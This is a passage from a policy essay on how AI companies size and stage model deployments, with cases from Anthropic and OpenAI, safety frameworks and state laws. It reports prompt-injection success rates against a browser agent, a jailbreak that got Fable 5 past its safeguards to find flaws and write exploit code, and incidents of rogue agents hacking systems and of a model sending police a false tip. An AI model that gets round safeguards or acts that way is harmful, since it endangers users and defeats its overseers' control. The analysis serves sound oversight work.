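Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". But the pilot had limits besides the number of users. By default, the agent asked before publishing or buying anything, or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked it from financial sites and asked for volunteers whose computers held nothing sensitive or safety-critical. The 11.2% came from an experimental mode in which the agent acted with fewer of these checks, so the rate in ordinary use was probably lower.

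Anthropic has since widened access twice:

| Stage | Who could use the agent | Success rate of test attacks, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with the best model |
| 2026 | Subscribers on every paid plan | 0% to 0.3%, depending on the model |

Anthropic linked both expansions to its test results. In November 2025 it wrote that the improvements had "informed our decision" to expand. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says the newer defences "give us the confidence" to open the agent to all paying users. Neither announcement explains how many users a given attack rate would justify.

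The formula for expected failures gives a rough check. If every user meets the same number of attacks, 1,000 users at a success rate of 11.2% suffer as many successful attacks as 8,000 users at 1.4% or about 37,000 users at 0.3%. Anthropic didn't say how many people the later stages covered, but its paid plans almost certainly have far more than 37,000 subscribers. The number of users therefore probably grew faster than the success rate fell. The harm per successful attack may also have fallen, since Anthropic checked the successful attacks in its latest test by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

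The rates in the table come from different tests, and a later test cast doubt on the second rate. In November 2025, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.4% of the time with the new safeguards. Anthropic later collected stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. These succeeded 16.7% of the time against the same model with the strongest safeguards of November 2025. Anthropic had also changed its grading method and some of the model's settings, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But if real attackers were as good as the later red-teamers, a company that had used the 1.4% figure to size its second stage would have admitted about 12 times too many users.

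In the third stage, Anthropic also began letting the agent act without the user's approval when a classifier (a smaller AI system that checks for problems) judged the action safe. Widening breadth and permission together makes it harder to find the cause if incidents increase. Before the first expansion, Anthropic had said it wanted the attack rates "much closer to zero". It did not name a rate at which it would expand the deployment or withdraw the agent.

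### Claude Mythos and its public version

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, who could use it only for cyber defence. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Access to it and its successors changed several times over the year:

| 2026 | Who had access | Main reason for the change |
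|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Partners get Mythos Preview | The model's hacking ability |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5; partners get Mythos 5 | New safeguards on Fable 5 |
| 12 June | No customers have either model | An order from the US government |
| Late June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5 | Government approval |
| 1 July | The public regains Fable 5 | The government lifts its order |
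| November | The public gets Fable 5.2; vetted applicants get Mythos 5.2 | Filters for the public, vetting for specialists |

Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the April restriction on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and it concludes that catastrophic risks remained low. It adds that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even with a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic set the limit outside its formal process for such decisions, by judging what the model could do in the wrong hands.

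Anthropic also judged that Mythos Preview could not yet dramatically speed up AI research, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". It said it would keep monitoring how much the model contributed to its research. Under a sizing rule, the lower confidence would have reduced how much Anthropic could use the model for that research, unless the earlier limit had left room to spare.

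Restricting access to Mythos Preview also reduced what Anthropic could learn about its safeguards. The company pays outsiders to report ways around its filters against chemical and biological misuse, and it studies real attempts at misuse. Because so few people had the model, Anthropic planned to base both kinds of work on its generally available models.

Anthropic had said wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It released Fable 5 two months after announcing the restriction. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 hands risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to break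 the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. So Anthropic based its decision to widen access on new safeguards and their test results, and didn't cite a clean record among the partners.

The partners were about 40 technology firms at first, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page mentions a later extension to about 150 more organisations. With Fable 5, access then rose in one step to hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count.

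The company was more gradual about which requests the model would answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, to increase confidence that they catch all the harmful ones. Anthropic made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and expected to block fewer harmless requests as testing continued. This is close to a sizing rule for permission, because Anthropic permits a narrower range of requests when it has more doubt about the classifiers. It has not said how large the margin should be for a given level of doubt.

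By November 2026 the split had become a standing arrangement. Anyone can use Fable 5.2 with its filters, while security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. The case for releasing Fable 5.2 rests mainly on the filters, while the case for Mythos 5.2 depends more on vetting and monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. If a company that separates its users this way loses confidence in its vetting, it doesn't have to restrict the public version.

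### Three days from release to withdrawal

The order of 12 June followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws and all of them could write the same exploit code. On this evidence, attackers could get the same help from other models.

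Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. The company said every safeguard in the industry has some weakness of this kind, and someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It relied on making such methods hard to develop and on monitoring to detect their use. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the government's response was proportionate, because the public account of the evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

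The size of the withdrawal had little to do with the size of the risk. Anthropic cut off everyone, not only the foreign nationals the order covered, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer that wants to restrict access in proportion to a problem has to build the controls beforehand. With separate controls for each country, type of request and kind of user, it can shut off only the part of a deployment where its safety case has failed.

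Anthropic responded to the report with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The government lifted its order on 30 June. It had already approved some US organisations, so they regained the partners' version, which has fewer safeguards, before the public regained Fable 5.

Anthropic is now drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal has four criteria:

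- how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the method into a real attack
- how easily other people could find the method

Anthropic wants to use the scores to decide how strongly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. The Amazon method would presumably score low on the first criterion, because other models could do the same things. The scoring could become the basis of a rule for narrowing a deployment, but the published proposal doesn't say at what score a company should restrict access, or by how much.

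### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's request

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service. The evidence in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) was fairly reassuring. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed the model below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 hours of specialised chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

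OpenAI wrote that its thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used", and that it chose stronger safeguards and "a phased release" because of this uncertainty and the jump in the model's abilities. The model had passed its test, but OpenAI wasn't sure the test covered everything, which is the reasoning behind a sizing rule.

The same announcement gives a more direct reason for the small first stage, though uncertainty may explain why OpenAI wanted stages at all. OpenAI had shown the government its plans, and began "at their request" with a few partners, whose identities it shared with the government. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

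The public release began on 9 July, 13 days later. Quartz (2026) reports that it followed approval from the Trump administration, whose agencies had been evaluating the model. OpenAI had said from the start that it planned a general release within weeks, so the preview worked much like a canary release, which widens unless something goes wrong. OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. It could learn much more about the second than the first from two weeks with chosen partners, because they were unlikely to include people who wanted to misuse the model.

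An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for such reviews. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), developers of the most capable models could give the government confidential access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The 30-day limit on the review doesn't depend on what the reviewers find or on how many people will get the model.

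OpenAI also set some of its limits for commercial or practical reasons. For example, it planned to offer a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol on another company's chips, at first only to selected customers because it had too little capacity. Anthropic limited the second stage of its browser agent's release to subscribers on a particular plan. Such limits reduce exposure as effectively as any others, but a company will lift them when it has more chips or wants more subscribers, whether or not its safety case has improved.

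### Internal use as exposure

A model used only inside a company may have few users, but it often has wide permissions and does a lot of work. If 2,000 employees each have an agent do 100 tasks a day, that is 200,000 tasks a day, 20 times as many as in a pilot with 1,000 customers who each give the agent ten tasks a day. The employees' agents may also be able to change the company's code and the systems that train its next model.

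*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reports that many employees of both companies no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. More than two dozen people told Axios about the debate. Some want to keep future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. Past incidents support this. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious ones, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The sources are anonymous and few compared with the companies' staff, so we can't tell from the article how common these views are.

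During internal use, a company's own engineers see the model's work closely and can report strange behaviour within hours. But they use the model for a narrower range of tasks than the public does, and hardly any of them will try to misuse it. A long period of internal use can therefore support a claim about how an agent treats the company's code, but it provides little evidence about what a criminal could do with the agent.

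Anthropic has begun to limit its internal use of its own models. Before it gave staff general access to an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, it held a 24-hour alignment review for the first time, to gain assurance that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. Access depended on the result, and when the model passed, Anthropic made it widely available internally. After using the model, the company found some problems in its safety processes.

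In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a longer wait as an experiment. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work that makes later models more capable. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic's wait limits one use of a model for a fixed time, however strong the safety evidence is. It gives the company time to find problems, but it would be closer to a sizing rule if it ended only when certain tests had given good enough results.

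Fourteen days may also be too short to find some failures. A false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 wasn't discovered for two months. If a new model did something similar on its first day, Anthropic could use it for capabilities research for six weeks before anyone knew. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have covered that delay, but it would also have held up the company's research for longer.

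In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated how much these waits would slow progress. If a company kept to the 14-day wait throughout, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks in the median estimate. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs, and they measure lost time rather than reduced risk.

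Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause applies to public use, while the 14-day wait applies to the company's own use. Separate limits make sense because better misuse filters do little to stop a model from damaging its developer's systems.

Anthropic has also limited training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes a pause of several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July. In November, this time without an incident, the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks because it had decided that it needed better security and alignment first. The delay postpones future exposure but, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, doesn't affect the models that customers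 already have.

### What the companies' frameworks require

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, requires regular reports on the overall risk from the company's models. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must also explain how that model changes the analysis. Earlier versions focused on whether a model had crossed a threshold that called for a set level of protection. An overall assessment leaves more room to discuss uncertainty, and the system card for Mythos Preview discusses a good deal of it. But the requirements that the card describes cover what Anthropic must assess and publish, and don't specify how many users a model can have given its assessment.

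The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for requiring safeguards. A model with "High" ability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one with "Critical" ability needs them during development too. GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold, but OpenAI still cited uncertainty as a reason for releasing it in phases. OpenAI could not use the thresholds to decide how large the first phase should be.

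Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before externally launching a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal deployments, but small internal trials don't need the same review. Once a safety case passes, the framework doesn't set the size of the deployment according to how convincingly it passed.

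One advantage of gates over sizing rules is that outsiders can more easily check whether a company complied. If a company must complete a review before releasing a model, anyone can compare the dates of the review and the release, but if it may release the model "as widely as the evidence supports", a critic has to dispute the evidence. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks that even gates can't avoid contested judgements, because people know so little about how to measure these risks. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which a regulator could measure without judging a safety case.

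### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to a rule for staged deployment, because it suggests staged access as a safeguard. But its main commitment is still to a yes-or-no decision about whether to proceed. Staged access is one option among several, and the company decides how large each stage is.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, which is unusual because it treats a model as possibly dangerous before any customer has it. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law lets developers decide how strong the evidence must be.

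New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in most respects to California's law. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fast reports could help a developer or regulator decide when to narrow a deployment, though the law has no rule for how much to narrow it after an incident.

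Both states use revenue to decide which companies face the strictest duties, and California uses the computing power used in training to decide which models count. Neither criterion measures how widely a particular model is released, so a large developer that offers a new model to 1,000 customers has much the same duty to publish as one that offers it to 100 million.
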